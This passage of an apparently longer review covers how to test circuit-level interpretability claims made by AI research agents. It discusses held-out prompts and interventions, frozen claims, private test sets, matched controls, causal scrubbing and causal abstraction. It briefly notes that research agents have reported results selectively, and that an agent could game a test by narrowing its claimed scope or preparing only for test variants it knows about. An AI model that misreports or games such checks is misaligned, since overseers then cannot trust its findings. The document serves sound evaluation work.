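| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.93 |

The first-box circuit's shortfall on questions about the eighth box was 0.66. The paper's main text describes this as a fall from 0.93 to 0.27 and gives 0.93 as the circuit's score on first-box questions, but the full results give that score as 0.80. The eighth-box circuit did transfer to first-box questions. It scored 1.22 on them, which means it gave the right answer a larger lead than the full model does.

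Suppose an agent found the first-box circuit and claimed that it carries out entity binding in Qwen. New first-box prompts would support the claim, and so would prompts about boxes 2 to 7, though less strongly. Testing all eight positions together would give an average of 0.70, which might still pass and would hide the position where the circuit recovers about a quarter of the model's behaviour. The tester therefore needs to score each variant separately. Pooling prompts is also a problem during discovery, because a circuit found on a mixture of two tasks can be faithful to both.

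If the agent had claimed only that the circuit answers questions about the first box, the eighth-box result would not count against the claim. This gives an agent a reason to state a narrow scope, though a narrow claim is less useful. A reasonable procedure is to let the agent state the scope and then draw variants from all of it, including the edges. Some tests outside the stated scope are also useful, because they show whether the claim really fails there.

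### When two different circuits count as one mechanism

Rerunning the discovery algorithm on new prompts to see whether it returns the agent's circuit is a poor test. When Rai and colleagues split the prompts for one variant into two halves and found a circuit on each, the circuits shared only 58% of the edges that appeared in either. Median overlap was 54% for pairs of variants that transferred in both directions, 55% for pairs that transferred in only one, and 45% for pairs that failed in both, so it would be hard to classify individual pairs by overlap.

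In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with a task in which the model must copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Each prompt has five random words, a target word and ten distracting words, then repeats the first five words, after which the model should produce the target. They took the words from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common, or from a control mixture that follows natural word frequencies. The rule for finding the answer is the same in all five conditions. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

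Circuits for rare words were larger in the four bigger models, and circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band. In the largest model, only 15% of the edges found in at least one of the five conditions appeared in all of them. Someone comparing the diagrams might have concluded that the model copies rare and common words differently.

Bayat Makou and colleagues interpreted the circuits as one mechanism based on their interventions. They started with the edges shared by all five conditions and added the edges found in only one band. The added edges improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band, so they weren't specific to that band. The researchers also built a circuit from the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions. In every model except the smallest, this circuit recovered at least 99% of the accuracy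 gap between the all-condition core and the full circuit.

Their remaining test copied the residual stream at the last token from one prompt to another with a different answer, and checked whether the model then gave the first prompt's answer. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference. This is probably the weakest of the three results, because in two of those models the swap worked best at the last layer, where the vector may contain little more than the answer.

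A test's failure to find a difference is informative only if the test could have found one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten tiny transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Six of the ten learned both rules, and separate ablations confirmed that the rules depended on different components. The same procedure then found different mechanisms in all six, by criteria they had fixed beforehand. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other at all.

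The two studies' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Moving a question from the first box to the eighth may change which information the model has to use, while replacing common words with rare ones doesn't change the copying rule. Both studies use transfer to decide whether two mechanisms differ, but the researchers interpret one-way transfer differently. Rai and colleagues take it as a sign that one mechanism includes the other or that the two partly overlap. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common ones, but circuits for more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the size of the rare-word circuits. Size can't explain the one-way cases that Rai and colleagues found, because all of their circuits had the same number of edges.

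The copying study covers one family of models, and a smaller version on subject-verb agreement repeated only some of the tests. ACDC keeps or deletes an edge for all token positions at once, so two bands that used the same edge at different positions would look alike. That would be a serious limitation for a task like entity binding.

Repeated runs of ACDC on the same band of words in the largest model produced circuits that shared as few as 21% of their edges but did equally well on one another's prompts. An agent should therefore not claim to have found the only circuit for a behaviour, and a second circuit found elsewhere neither confirms nor refutes the first. To test the agent's claim, the tester has to intervene on the model using the circuit the agent named, with new prompts.

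### Prompts chosen because the circuit fails on them

A random sample shows how a circuit usually behaves. A tester can also look for the inputs on which it behaves worst. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) did this for three circuits published in 2022 and 2023: the IOI circuit, one that completes a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1812 to 18" with a number larger than 12, and one that predicts the next parameter in a Python function's documentation.

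For each task, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 others that supplied replacement activations, making a million pairs. In each pair, they kept the circuit intact, resample-ablated the rest of the model, and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical.

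| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

The greater-than circuit did well, giving the same top answer as the model even in its ten worst cases. Its divergence was high in those cases because few completions are allowed when the starting year ends in 94, and ablating with a prompt whose year ends in 01 makes nearly all completions look acceptable. The documentation circuit did badly when the replacement prompt contained a parameter named "file", which it then tended to predict even though the original prompt had no such parameter. The IOI circuit did worst on sentences about romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. The suspected cause is that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts.

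These were ordinary sentences from the task's own dataset, which had only eight objects, so they fell within the claim's scope. But the test was harsher than the circuits' original test. Earlier IOI experiments replaced activations with those from a sentence that differed only in the names. In this study the replacement sentence could also have a different place and object, so ablation removed information that the original claim did not cover. KL divergence also covers the whole vocabulary, whereas Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% measures only one name's lead over another, so some of the gap may come from words unrelated to names.

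The ten worst pairs found in a search of a million show that the circuit can fail, but not how often it fails on romantic objects. The researchers also looked at these failures to form their hypothesis that romantic objects cause them, so testing it takes a new set of sentences with romantic and ordinary objects. If the agent repairs its circuit to handle kisses, the sentences about kisses become part of its discovery set.

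To estimate the rate of failure, the tester goes back to random sampling. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how many samples are needed to bound a high percentile of the divergence without assuming anything about the distribution's shape. If a tester draws 1,282 independent samples, sorts them by divergence and takes the value 96% of the way up, that value is at least as high as the true 95th percentile with 95% probability. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% probability takes 31,236 samples, using a margin of 0.05 percentage points. Both sample sizes are practical for a small model. The bounds apply only to the distribution the tester sampled from, so testing sentences with the usual eight objects gives no guarantee about sentences with a ninth object.

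### New interventions on the same prompts

The prompts can stay the same if the agent didn't use the intervention. The most useful test is often a new combination of interventions. For example, an agent that had ablated each head of the Llama addition circuit separately would have missed the backup role of L16H1.

Mueller and colleagues ran into what may be the same problem with whole circuits. One method they compared measures the exact effect of patching each edge and builds a circuit from the edges with the largest effects. It did very well on IOI in GPT-2 small, but in the smallest Qwen-2.5 model it scored 0.49 on the same task, where 0 is perfect and a random circuit scored 0.72. Methods that only estimate the effects scored between 0.01 and 0.19. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. The exact method is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and the effect of removing one edge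 may be a poor guide to the effect of removing many.

The kind of ablation can change the result as much as the choice of components. In the largest model that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, adding one band's own edges to the shared core raised accuracy on that band by 0.756 when they replaced the other edges with activations from another prompt, by 0.141 when they used averages, and by 0.004 when they used zeros. Zeros left most of the larger models close to guessing, so the last figure mostly reflects the damage the zeros did. An agent that claims "these edges restore the behaviour" is making that claim for one kind of ablation.

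A tester also has to decide which connections to keep for each component in the circuit. A common method keeps all of a component's outgoing connections, while a stricter one keeps only those listed in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the same shared core both ways. Accuracy was higher under the lenient method by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85 in the largest. In the largest model, an agent using the lenient method would see a nearly complete circuit that fails almost entirely under the strict one.

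Suppose an agent has found a steering direction that raises "Mary" relative to "John" and has tried it only at positive strengths α. A negative α is then a real test, because the same claim predicts that "John" will gain. A very large α is less useful because it pushes the activations far outside the range the model produces on ordinary text, so a failure there may have little to do with names.

A new intervention is a fair test only if the agent's account implies something about its result. The claim that head 9.9 copies the name it attends to, for example, implies what should happen when the tester patches in another name, steers the head's output or ablates the head. It implies much less about what happens when the tester zeroes half the model.

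### Held-out behaviours test the method

Some studies hold out whole behaviours, which tests the method that produces the claims rather than a single claim. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a small neural network, called a policy, to find circuits in GPT-2 small by trial and error. The policy is not a language model and doesn't describe what components do. It starts with 3,000 candidate edges and repeatedly chooses some to delete. It is rewarded for a smaller circuit and heavily penalised if faithfulness falls below a target.

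Khadka trained the policy on twelve behaviours (four variants each of IOI, the greater-than task and the Python documentation task), then froze it and applied it to seven others. These included completing the acronym in "The Federal Reserve Board (FR", naming a country's capital and answering simple syllogisms. The resulting circuits had a faithfulness of 0.997 for choosing the right pronoun for a named person and 0.826 for one of the syllogisms.

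Because the policy had learned to maximise faithfulness, a high score could mean only that it had learned to satisfy the reward. Khadka therefore ran three checks that played no part in training:

- Necessity: ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model intact. Faithfulness fell to between −0.05 and 0.04, so little of the behaviour survived.
- Specificity: replace the circuit with a random one of the same size. Its faithfulness was 0.00 for all seven behaviours.
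- Known components: count how many of the heads and MLP layers that earlier researchers had identified appear in the circuit. The count was 42 out of 44 over the six behaviours with such a list.

The first check is a good example of a new intervention, because training rewarded a circuit for working alone and never for whether removing it hurt the model's performance. The other two are easier to pass. Almost any sensible method will beat random edges. The circuits had between 480 and 1,175 edges in a model with only 156 heads and MLP layers, so they could include most of the known components even if the method hadn't identified those components as important.

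Khadka tested the policy on new behaviours but may not have used new prompts to score the circuits it found. Khadka generated twenty pairs of prompts for each behaviour, and the main text mentions no separate set for scoring. On each held-out behaviour, the frozen policy made several attempts and kept the most faithful circuit. If the same twenty pairs were used to choose the best attempt and to score it, the score is somewhat too high. Khadka also trained the policy for 80 further rounds on each new behaviour, which cut the circuit with a faithfulness of 0.826 from 1,175 edges to 290 and raised its faithfulness to 0.920. Those results are useful, but the behaviours were no longer held out.

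A method's success on held-out behaviours is a reason to expect its next claim to be right, provided that the next behaviour resembles the earlier ones. That success doesn't show which of the method's claims are wrong. If nine of an agent's first ten circuits hold up, someone about to rely on the eleventh still has to test it.

### Freezing the claim

New prompts and interventions are held out only if the claim comes first, so the agent has to submit a fixed, dated text before the tester produces any results. The text has to specify the components, their roles, the inputs, the predicted effects, the measure, and the result that would count as a failure. Otherwise the agent can use any detail left unspecified to defend a failed claim. For example, it can dismiss a failure on the romantic sentences by saying the claim was about ordinary gifts, or choose whichever measure shows an effect.

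Bayat Makou and colleagues worked in this order even though no agent was involved. Using a different ACDC threshold for each frequency band could have produced differences between the circuits, so they chose one threshold per model on the control mixture, using validation prompts separate from the test prompts, and applied it unchanged to every band.

A failed claim may still be nearly right, so the agent should be allowed to revise it. The revised claim needs a new draw of prompts and interventions, which are easy to produce here. Even with fresh data, repeated attempts make a false claim more likely to pass by chance, so the tester should record the number of attempts and raise the standard accordingly.

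### Who holds the test

Research agents have reported their own results selectively or mixed them up. Neither problem can affect the verdict if someone else runs the new interventions with their own code, though in principle an agent could run them itself after freezing its claim.

The tester also has to keep the choice of variants secret until the claim is frozen. An agent that knows the test will cover boxes 1 and 4 can examine those two positions and neglect the eighth. The IOI templates can be public, because knowing the form of the sentences doesn't tell the agent what its claim will get wrong. The tester could publish a broad list of possible variants and interventions, then select from it at random after the agent submits its claim. The agent would then have to prepare for the whole list.

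Published experiments are harder to keep from the agent. Claude Opus 4.1 could recall the IOI circuit without running anything, and it may also remember what happened when Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary. Repeating that experiment would not be a held-out test for this model, even if the agent had never run it. The same worry applies when the tester is a language model. A second copy of the agent's model would keep the prompts separate from the agent, but it might come up with the same kinds of prompts and overlook the same weaknesses.

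Mueller and colleagues divided the data for each task in the MIB benchmark into four parts. Researchers find circuits on the training set, tune their methods on the validation set and try them out on a public test set. Only the organisers have the fourth part, the private test set. Researchers upload their circuits through a submission portal, and the organisers' system evaluates them and posts the scores on a public leaderboard. The person submitting a circuit can't look at the private prompts or choose which results to report.

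The design suits a benchmark, which has to compare many methods on the same data. A tester judging one agent's claim could improve on it. A fixed private set becomes less useful over time, because each returned score reveals a little about its contents and a determined submitter can keep adjusting a circuit until the score rises. A tester with a prompt generator can draw new prompts for every claim. MIB also publishes the kind of intervention in advance, so only the prompts are secret. The intervention replaces activations outside the circuit with those from paired prompts, and anyone can study such pairs in the public data.

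MIB's circuit track also scores faithfulness alone, so its private test set can't check the roles that an agent assigns to the heads.

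## How does a claim in words become a prediction that can fail?

MIB can score a list of heads automatically because the list alone determines what to ablate, but a sentence such as "head 9.9 copies the name it attends to" doesn't specify an experiment. To test the sentence, someone has to find an intervention that should have different effects depending on whether the sentence is true, and predict the effect if it is.

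### A worked example

Suppose an agent has studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and reports that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 supply the right name. All the numbers in this example are invented. Nobody could refute this report, because "the right name" could mean whatever name the model ends up choosing. The agent has to specify a variable, which is a quantity that has a value on every sentence, and the components that carry it. In the revised report, claim A, the variable is the name that occurs once, the three heads' combined output at the final "to" carries it, and that output raises the name's logit.

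The agent also states that its claim covers sentences that introduce two people, in either order, and name the giver twice. Every prompt in its discovery set introduced the recipient first, so "in either order" extends the claim beyond those prompts.

In those prompts Mary is both the name that occurs once and the name that comes first, so claim B, that the heads copy the name that comes first, fits the agent's evidence just as well. Both claims predict the drop in Mary's lead over John, from 3.5 to 1.5, when the agent ablated the heads. The tester needs sentences on which A and B disagree, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where Mary is still the right answer. Ablating the heads lowers Mary's lead if A is true, because they raise her logit, and increases it if B is true, because they raise John's. B would also mean that the rest of the model outweighs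 the heads' push toward John on these sentences. That is less natural, but nothing in the discovery set excludes it.

Rival hypotheses like B are often easy to find. The agent that Haklay and colleagues ran on head 9.9 had itself considered a version of B, so a tester could start with the hypotheses an agent rejected.

The tester then writes down how large each effect should be. The agent's ablation reduced Mary's lead by 2.0, so if the heads do the same job in either order, ablating them should also reduce the lead by about 2.0 on the new sentences. The tester accepts any reduction from 1 to 3. Without a range, a reduction of 0.05 would count in favour of A, although it would mean the heads barely affect the answer when the giver comes first.

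Patching gives another prediction. The tester runs the model on "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a drink to", saves the three heads' outputs at the final "to", and copies them into the run on the sentence that starts with John and Mary. Bob occurs once and Alice comes first, so A predicts that Bob's logit will rise relative to Alice's, and B predicts that it will fall. Neither name occurs in the sentence that receives the patch, so nothing else in the model should favour either of them. If the heads instead write a signal like "choose the second person in the sentence", the two logits would stay about equal, which would refute both claims.

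Finally, the tester ablates two random heads from layer 9 and one from layer 10, all outside the circuit. Both claims predict almost no change. If removing any three late heads reduced Mary's lead by 2.0, the main ablation would provide little evidence about the three heads it removed.

| Experiment on new sentences | A predicts | B predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the heads, recipient introduced first: change in the correct name's lead | −3 to −1 | −3 to −1 | −1.9 |
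| Ablate the heads, giver introduced first: change in the correct name's lead | −3 to −1 | +1 to +3 | −1.6 |
| Patch the heads from the Alice and Bob sentence: change in Bob's logit minus Alice's | +1 to +3 | −3 to −1 | +0.6 |
| Ablate three random heads, giver introduced first: change in the correct name's lead | −0.3 to +0.3 | −0.3 to +0.3 | −0.1 |

A gets three of the four predictions right and B gets two. Both of B's correct predictions are in rows where A predicts the same thing, so they don't distinguish the two claims. In the two rows where the claims differ, B gets the direction wrong both times, so the tester can discard it.

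A would pass if the frozen rule counted only directions, but fail if it required every result to be in range, because the patch moved Bob less than predicted. The heads' output may partly identify a position in the sentence and only partly a name. The agent can revise its claim to reflect this and submit it for a new test.

### Controls that match the claim

The random heads rule out the possibility that ablating any late heads would have had the same effect. Other kinds of evidence have other trivial explanations to rule out. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) gives a control for each of three common kinds of evidence, developed while studying whether a language model's explanation of its own answer depends on what caused the answer.

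The models answered multiple-choice questions that began with the statement that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. This cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. When Eftekharizadeh then asked the models why they had chosen it, their explanations rarely mentioned the expert, doing so in less than 2% of cases for three of the four models in the study. The models might still use the cue internally while writing the explanation, and three kinds of experiment might seem to show that they do.

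| Evidence | Dull explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the effect on the explanation | These components matter for writing any text | Random components of the same type from the same layers |
| Activations from the answering run change the explanation when patched in | Any foreign activation would change it | Activations from a run in which the expert chose a different option |
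| A direction in the activations identifies the cue, and editing along it changes the output | Editing along any similar direction would change it | A direction fitted in the same way after scrambling the labels that say which option the cue named |

Patching in activations from the original answering run moved the measure of the explanation by 0.194. The control, which patched in activations from a run with a different cue, moved it by 0.189, so almost none of the effect depended on the cue's content.

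For the direction, Eftekharizadeh measured how far an edit moved the model's next-token probabilities, on a scale where 1 is the movement caused by actually changing the cue. The rule for accepting a direction used the ratio

share = |effect of the control direction| / |effect of the cue direction|

A direction passed only if its effect was distinguishable from zero, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the share was below 0.5, and the control's effect was close to zero. Eftekharizadeh fixed these thresholds before looking at the test data.

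In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted direction predicted differences between cues very accurately (R² of 0.955 on held-out data, where 1 is perfect). Erasing it had an effect of 0.0028, which is tiny but clearly above zero and larger than the effect of a random direction drawn to match the overall spread of the activations. But the result failed because the direction fitted to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the same effect. The scrambled-label control is imperfect because scrambling also changed which pairs of options the fitting procedure compared, but it is much more demanding than a random direction.

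Another result did not replicate on held-out data. In a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, erasing the direction had an effect of +0.0018 on the data used for final design choices, and the confidence interval excluded zero. On the test data, the effect was −0.0006 and the interval included zero.

One result did pass. In the same 1B model, Eftekharizadeh replaced the activation's component along the cue direction with its value under a different cue. The effect was 0.00047 and met every condition of the rule. The result is doubtful, though, because the edit along the cue direction was about three times as large as the one along the scrambled direction and about twelve times as large as the one along the random direction, and a larger edit may have a larger effect simply because of its size. Scaling two directions to the same length doesn't make the edits equal, because an edit's size depends on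 how much the activation differs along that direction. Changing the cue also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer, so the experiment can't show which of the two changes mattered.

A failed control leaves a claim unproven. The explanation might still depend on the cue through a part of the model that Eftekharizadeh did not edit.

In the example with John and Mary, measuring Bob against Alice already deals with part of this problem, since a foreign activation that merely disrupts the model should affect both names about equally. But if the random heads write much smaller vectors than heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, ablating them is a smaller edit and will have a smaller effect regardless of what any of the heads do. The tester should therefore choose random heads whose outputs vary about as much as those three heads' outputs.

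### Tests that follow from the claim

A person chose the interventions in the worked example and could have overlooked a useful one. *Causal Scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022) describes a procedure that derives the interventions from the claim. The claim must consist of a graph of the model's computation, a simpler graph of the algorithm that the model supposedly carries out, and a correspondence between the two. It then implies that any part of the model with no counterpart in the algorithm is unimportant for the behaviour.

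A claim in this form permits two kinds of swap. Suppose a small network receives three numbers and decides whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The claim is that one component checks the first number, another checks the second, and the third number doesn't matter. On the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), the first component's activations should be interchangeable because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3, but the second component's should not be, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. The tester can also replace anything the claim treats as irrelevant, such as the third number, with its value from any input.

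Causal scrubbing works backwards from the model's output, replacing each activation with one chosen at random from those the claim permits, then doing the same for everything that feeds into it. All the replacements happen in the same run. If the claim is right, the model should perform about as well as before. The score is 100% if the model's loss (its prediction error) does not change, and 0% if the loss is as bad as when the correct answers are randomly shuffled.

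The procedure finds the test that decides between the two claims about names, without anyone having to design it. Take the sentence in which John comes first and Mary is the right answer. Claim B allows us to replace the heads' output with their output from any sentence that starts with John, including "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is John. If the heads copy the name that occurs once, this swap replaces a signal for Mary with a signal for John, and the model does worse. Claim A allows only swaps between sentences where Mary occurs once, which don't hurt the model's performance.

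This works only if the dataset contains both orders. If the recipient always comes first, A and B permit the same swaps and get the same score. Redwood Research lists as a limitation that the method cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data.

The researchers first tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. They believed that two heads checked whether the sequence started with an opening parenthesis and contained equal numbers of each kind, while a third head checked that no parenthesis closed before it had opened. Adding a detailed account of how the first two heads get their information gave a score of 88%. Adding one for the third head instead gave 84%, and adding both gave 72%. More detailed claims permit more swaps, so they have more ways to fail. A claim that treats the whole model as a single component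 permits no swap that could do damage, so it scores 100%. An acceptance test based on one score would therefore reward agents for vague claims unless it also required them to specify what each component does.

They also tested a claim about induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" occurred earlier and the text now reaches "A", these heads raise the probability of "B". The simplest account of the heads recovered only 35% of a two-layer model's performance. When the researchers revised the account to let the heads compare three consecutive tokens and let information travel along some additional routes, the score rose to 86%. An acceptance test would require the revised account to reach 86% again on held-out text.

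Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote that the method makes explanations look bad because, in his opinion, they are bad. He said it helped convince the group to stop working on interpretability. Another researcher replied that explanations of how small networks do modular arithmetic had held up quite well under a similar test. Shlegeris also argued that the procedure's complexity was justified because applying every swap at once produces a single number for the whole explanation. That number is hard to improve by choosing convenient experiments, but it doesn't show which part of a claim is wrong.

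Causal scrubbing checks only that performance survives when it should. The patch from the Alice and Bob sentence makes a different kind of prediction, that the output will change to a particular name. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a general definition that covers such predictions. It compares the network with the proposed algorithm and needs two maps. The map τ translates a state of the network into a state of the algorithm, for example from a pattern of activations to "the name is Bob". The map ω translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm describes the network exactly if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

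τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i)

Intervening on the network and then translating the result should give the same answer as translating the intervention and then applying it to the algorithm. The comparison requires both a map for results and a map for interventions, ω. Without ω, we wouldn't know which change to the algorithm to compare with a given patch.

The usual choice of i is an interchange intervention, the formal counterpart of patching in an activation from another input. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a task in which the input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair, then compares the two results. For the base input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". In a source input that starts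 with square, pentagon, the first pair doesn't match. Copying "doesn't match" from the source into the algorithm's variable for the first pair makes the two results agree, so the answer becomes "true". If certain neurons in the network carry that variable, copying their activations from the source input should also change the network's answer to "true".

Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to measure faithfulness. Unlike the faithfulness ratio in MIB, this accuracy tests the claimed roles of the components as well as which components are in the circuit.

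The accuracy depends on which swaps the tester includes. Geiger and colleagues point out that if the base and source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing and the result is ordinary accuracy. Swaps between different sentences with the same answer are nearly as uninformative. To compare claims A and B, the tester should compute the accuracy on swaps where their algorithms give different outputs.

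The measure is also strict, because it counts only whether the final outputs agree. If three heads carry part of a name, swapping them might raise Bob's logit by 2 but leave Mary as the model's answer, which would count as a failure. Geiger and colleagues define a graded version, in which the tester chooses a measure of distance between outputs and a probability for each intervention. The ranges in the worked example are a cruder way to account for partial effects.

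Interchange interventions have a further advantage over zero ablation. The usual way of building τ assigns algorithm states only to activations that some input produces. If no sentence makes a head output zeros, the zeroed output has no matching state in the algorithm, so the claim gives no definite prediction about the effect of zeroing the head.

### Who works out what the claim predicts?

Both formal methods need a graph or an algorithm, but agents write their claims in English, so someone has to translate. The agent that made the claim should not do this, even if it freezes its predictions along with the claim, because it may base them on its notes, unreported experiments or its memory of a published paper. Its predictions could then come true even though nobody could have derived them from the claim.

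In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in a benchmark about scientific data. For each of 300 tasks, they turned a mechanism described in a published paper into equations and used them to generate results for the conditions recorded in an unrelated real dataset. An agent analysed some of these results and wrote a hypothesis about what had produced them. A separate language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then received only the hypothesis and descriptions of comparisons the agent had not seen. For each comparison, it gave the probabilities that the outcome would decrease, stay the same or increase.

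Xie and colleagues also gave the interpreter either correct mechanisms, mismatched hypotheses or no hypothesis. The table shows how often the direction it rated most probable was correct.

| What the interpreter received | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct mechanism, with equations and numbers | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Correct mechanism, in words | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| Hypotheses from the best agent (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 64.9% | 50.8% |
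| Mismatched hypothesis | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| No hypothesis | 16.7% | 16.8% |

The top two rows matter most for circuit claims. On the hard tasks, the interpreter got about one comparison in six wrong when given a correct description without numbers. So some of a claim's failures will come from the wording or the interpreter. A tester can estimate how many by giving the same interpreter a correct description of a circuit that people already understand. An agent can reduce these failures by stating sizes as well as directions.

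The other agents did worse on the hard tasks with their own hypotheses (28% to 34%) than the interpreter did with mismatched ones. This is partly because many runs produced no valid hypothesis, and Xie and colleagues scored those runs as if the interpreter had received nothing.

Scoring predictions as probabilities penalises hypotheses that lead to confident mistakes. Xie and colleagues averaged −log p, where p is the probability that the interpreter gave to the true direction, so lower is better. Giving each direction a probability of one third would score 1.10. GPT-5.6 Sol's hypotheses scored 1.32 on the hard tasks, which is worse than giving equal probabilities, even though the direction the interpreter rated most probable was right half the time.

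A separate interpreter may also have memorized published circuits, so it might correctly predict the effect of ablating head 9.9 even from a poor description. The run with no hypothesis shows how much the interpreter can predict without the agent's description.

That comparison is the basis of Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, who measured how much research agents' explanations add to forecasts of experiments. Each case had a machine-learning model, a planned change to its training and an explanation of what the change would do. A language model forecast the effect on held-out performance from one of three contexts:

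- D: a description of the case and the planned change
- M: the same, plus the explanation written for that case
- S: the same, plus an explanation written for another case

The outcome and the forecaster stayed the same, so any difference in average error came from the added text. The gain over the description is error(D) − error(M), and the gain from having the right explanation is error(S) − error(M).

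Over 336 cases, Ning and colleagues could not confirm that the matched explanations made forecasts of the size of the effect more accurate than the description alone. In 72 cases about predicting molecular toxicity, the average error was 0.0206 with the description, 0.0204 with the matched explanation and 0.0202 with the other one. Both kinds of explanation did make the forecaster more consistent, as the gap between two forecasts of the same case fell by 64.5% with the matched explanation and by 59.1% with the other. Several interpreters who agree on what a circuit claim predicts may likewise all be wrong.

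To check whether the result arose because the forecaster ignored explanations, Ning and colleagues wrote explanations that described the true mechanism. These reduced the error by 2.60 percentage points compared with the description, so the forecaster could use good explanations.

The substitute explanations in the toxicity cases were a weak contrast, because each came from a case with the same assay, amount of data and planned change, and only the random seed differed. In 27 of 36 pairs, the real effects had the same sign. In a different set of 120 cases, the substitutes explained different interventions. The matched explanation did better than the substitute on one measure, the error in forecasting changes in loss, but its gain over the description alone was uncertain. The misleading explanations may have made the forecasts worse. A tester who compares an agent's claim only with a wrong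 claim could therefore overrate it, and needs to compare it with the description alone as well.

For a circuit claim, the description might be that the tester will ablate head 9.9, which is on the agent's list, on sentences where the giver comes first. A forecaster could guess from this that the right name will lose some of its lead, because heads on a circuit list usually matter. The claim gets credit only for predictions that are better than this guess. The patch from the Alice and Bob sentence is more useful, because a forecaster who knows only that the heads matter can't predict which name will rise.

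The description of an edit can reveal the edit's effect. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, guarded against this in CHIVE, a system that explains unexpected behaviour in language models by editing their prompts. The language model that described each edit could not see the edit's effect. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B read a short function with parameters called "max" and "min" and misstated its range in 26 of 30 responses. After an agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

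Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the rate moved by 50 points or more, and as false if it moved by 15 or less. They dropped the cases in between, which makes the labels reliable. Someone testing circuit claims can't drop those cases, so they need a rule for results between success and failure.

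They then asked whether tools that read a model's activations help an agent predict which claims are true. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, saw the conversation and the claim, and in some runs it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about activations
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words
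- a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into labelled features

None of the tools helped. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of calls and how much of the text each call covered. AUROC, the probability that the agent ranks a true claim above a false one, changed by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. Results were similar for a second model and with agents from OpenAI and Google.

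The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit targeted and the behaviour, but the agent had already seen both in the conversation. For the true claims, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly described them as cause and effect only 0.6% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive evidence. The experiments concerned edits to prompts, and an agent with access to a model's weights or circuits might do better. But an agent that builds a circuit claim mainly from attention patterns and logit-lens readings is in a similar position.

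CHIVE's agents could read activations but not change them. Patching an activation or editing a prompt would have let them run a version of the experiment whose result they were supposed to predict. Whoever derives predictions from a circuit claim needs the same restriction, because even one patching run on the held-out sentences would replace the prediction with a measurement.

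## How many interventions does a verdict take?

In the John and Mary example, each experiment produced one number, such as −1.6 for the change in Mary's lead. A real tester would get that number by averaging over many sentences. Another sample might give −1.3, or −0.9, which is outside the accepted range of −3 to −1. The tester needs enough sentences that the verdict doesn't depend on which ones were sampled.

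### What the score is an average of

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats this as an ordinary problem of estimating an average. Each test draws an input and an intervention at random, runs the model, and produces a score between 0 and 1. The tester wants to know the average over endless draws:

θ = average of Y(x, i), with x drawn from D and i drawn from Π

D is the distribution of inputs, such as sentences from the 15 IOI templates. Π is the distribution of interventions, such as patching three heads from a randomly chosen sentence. The score Y could be 1 when the network and the claimed algorithm agree after a swap and 0 when they don't, or it could be the normalised recovery from activation patching, clipped to the range 0 to 1.

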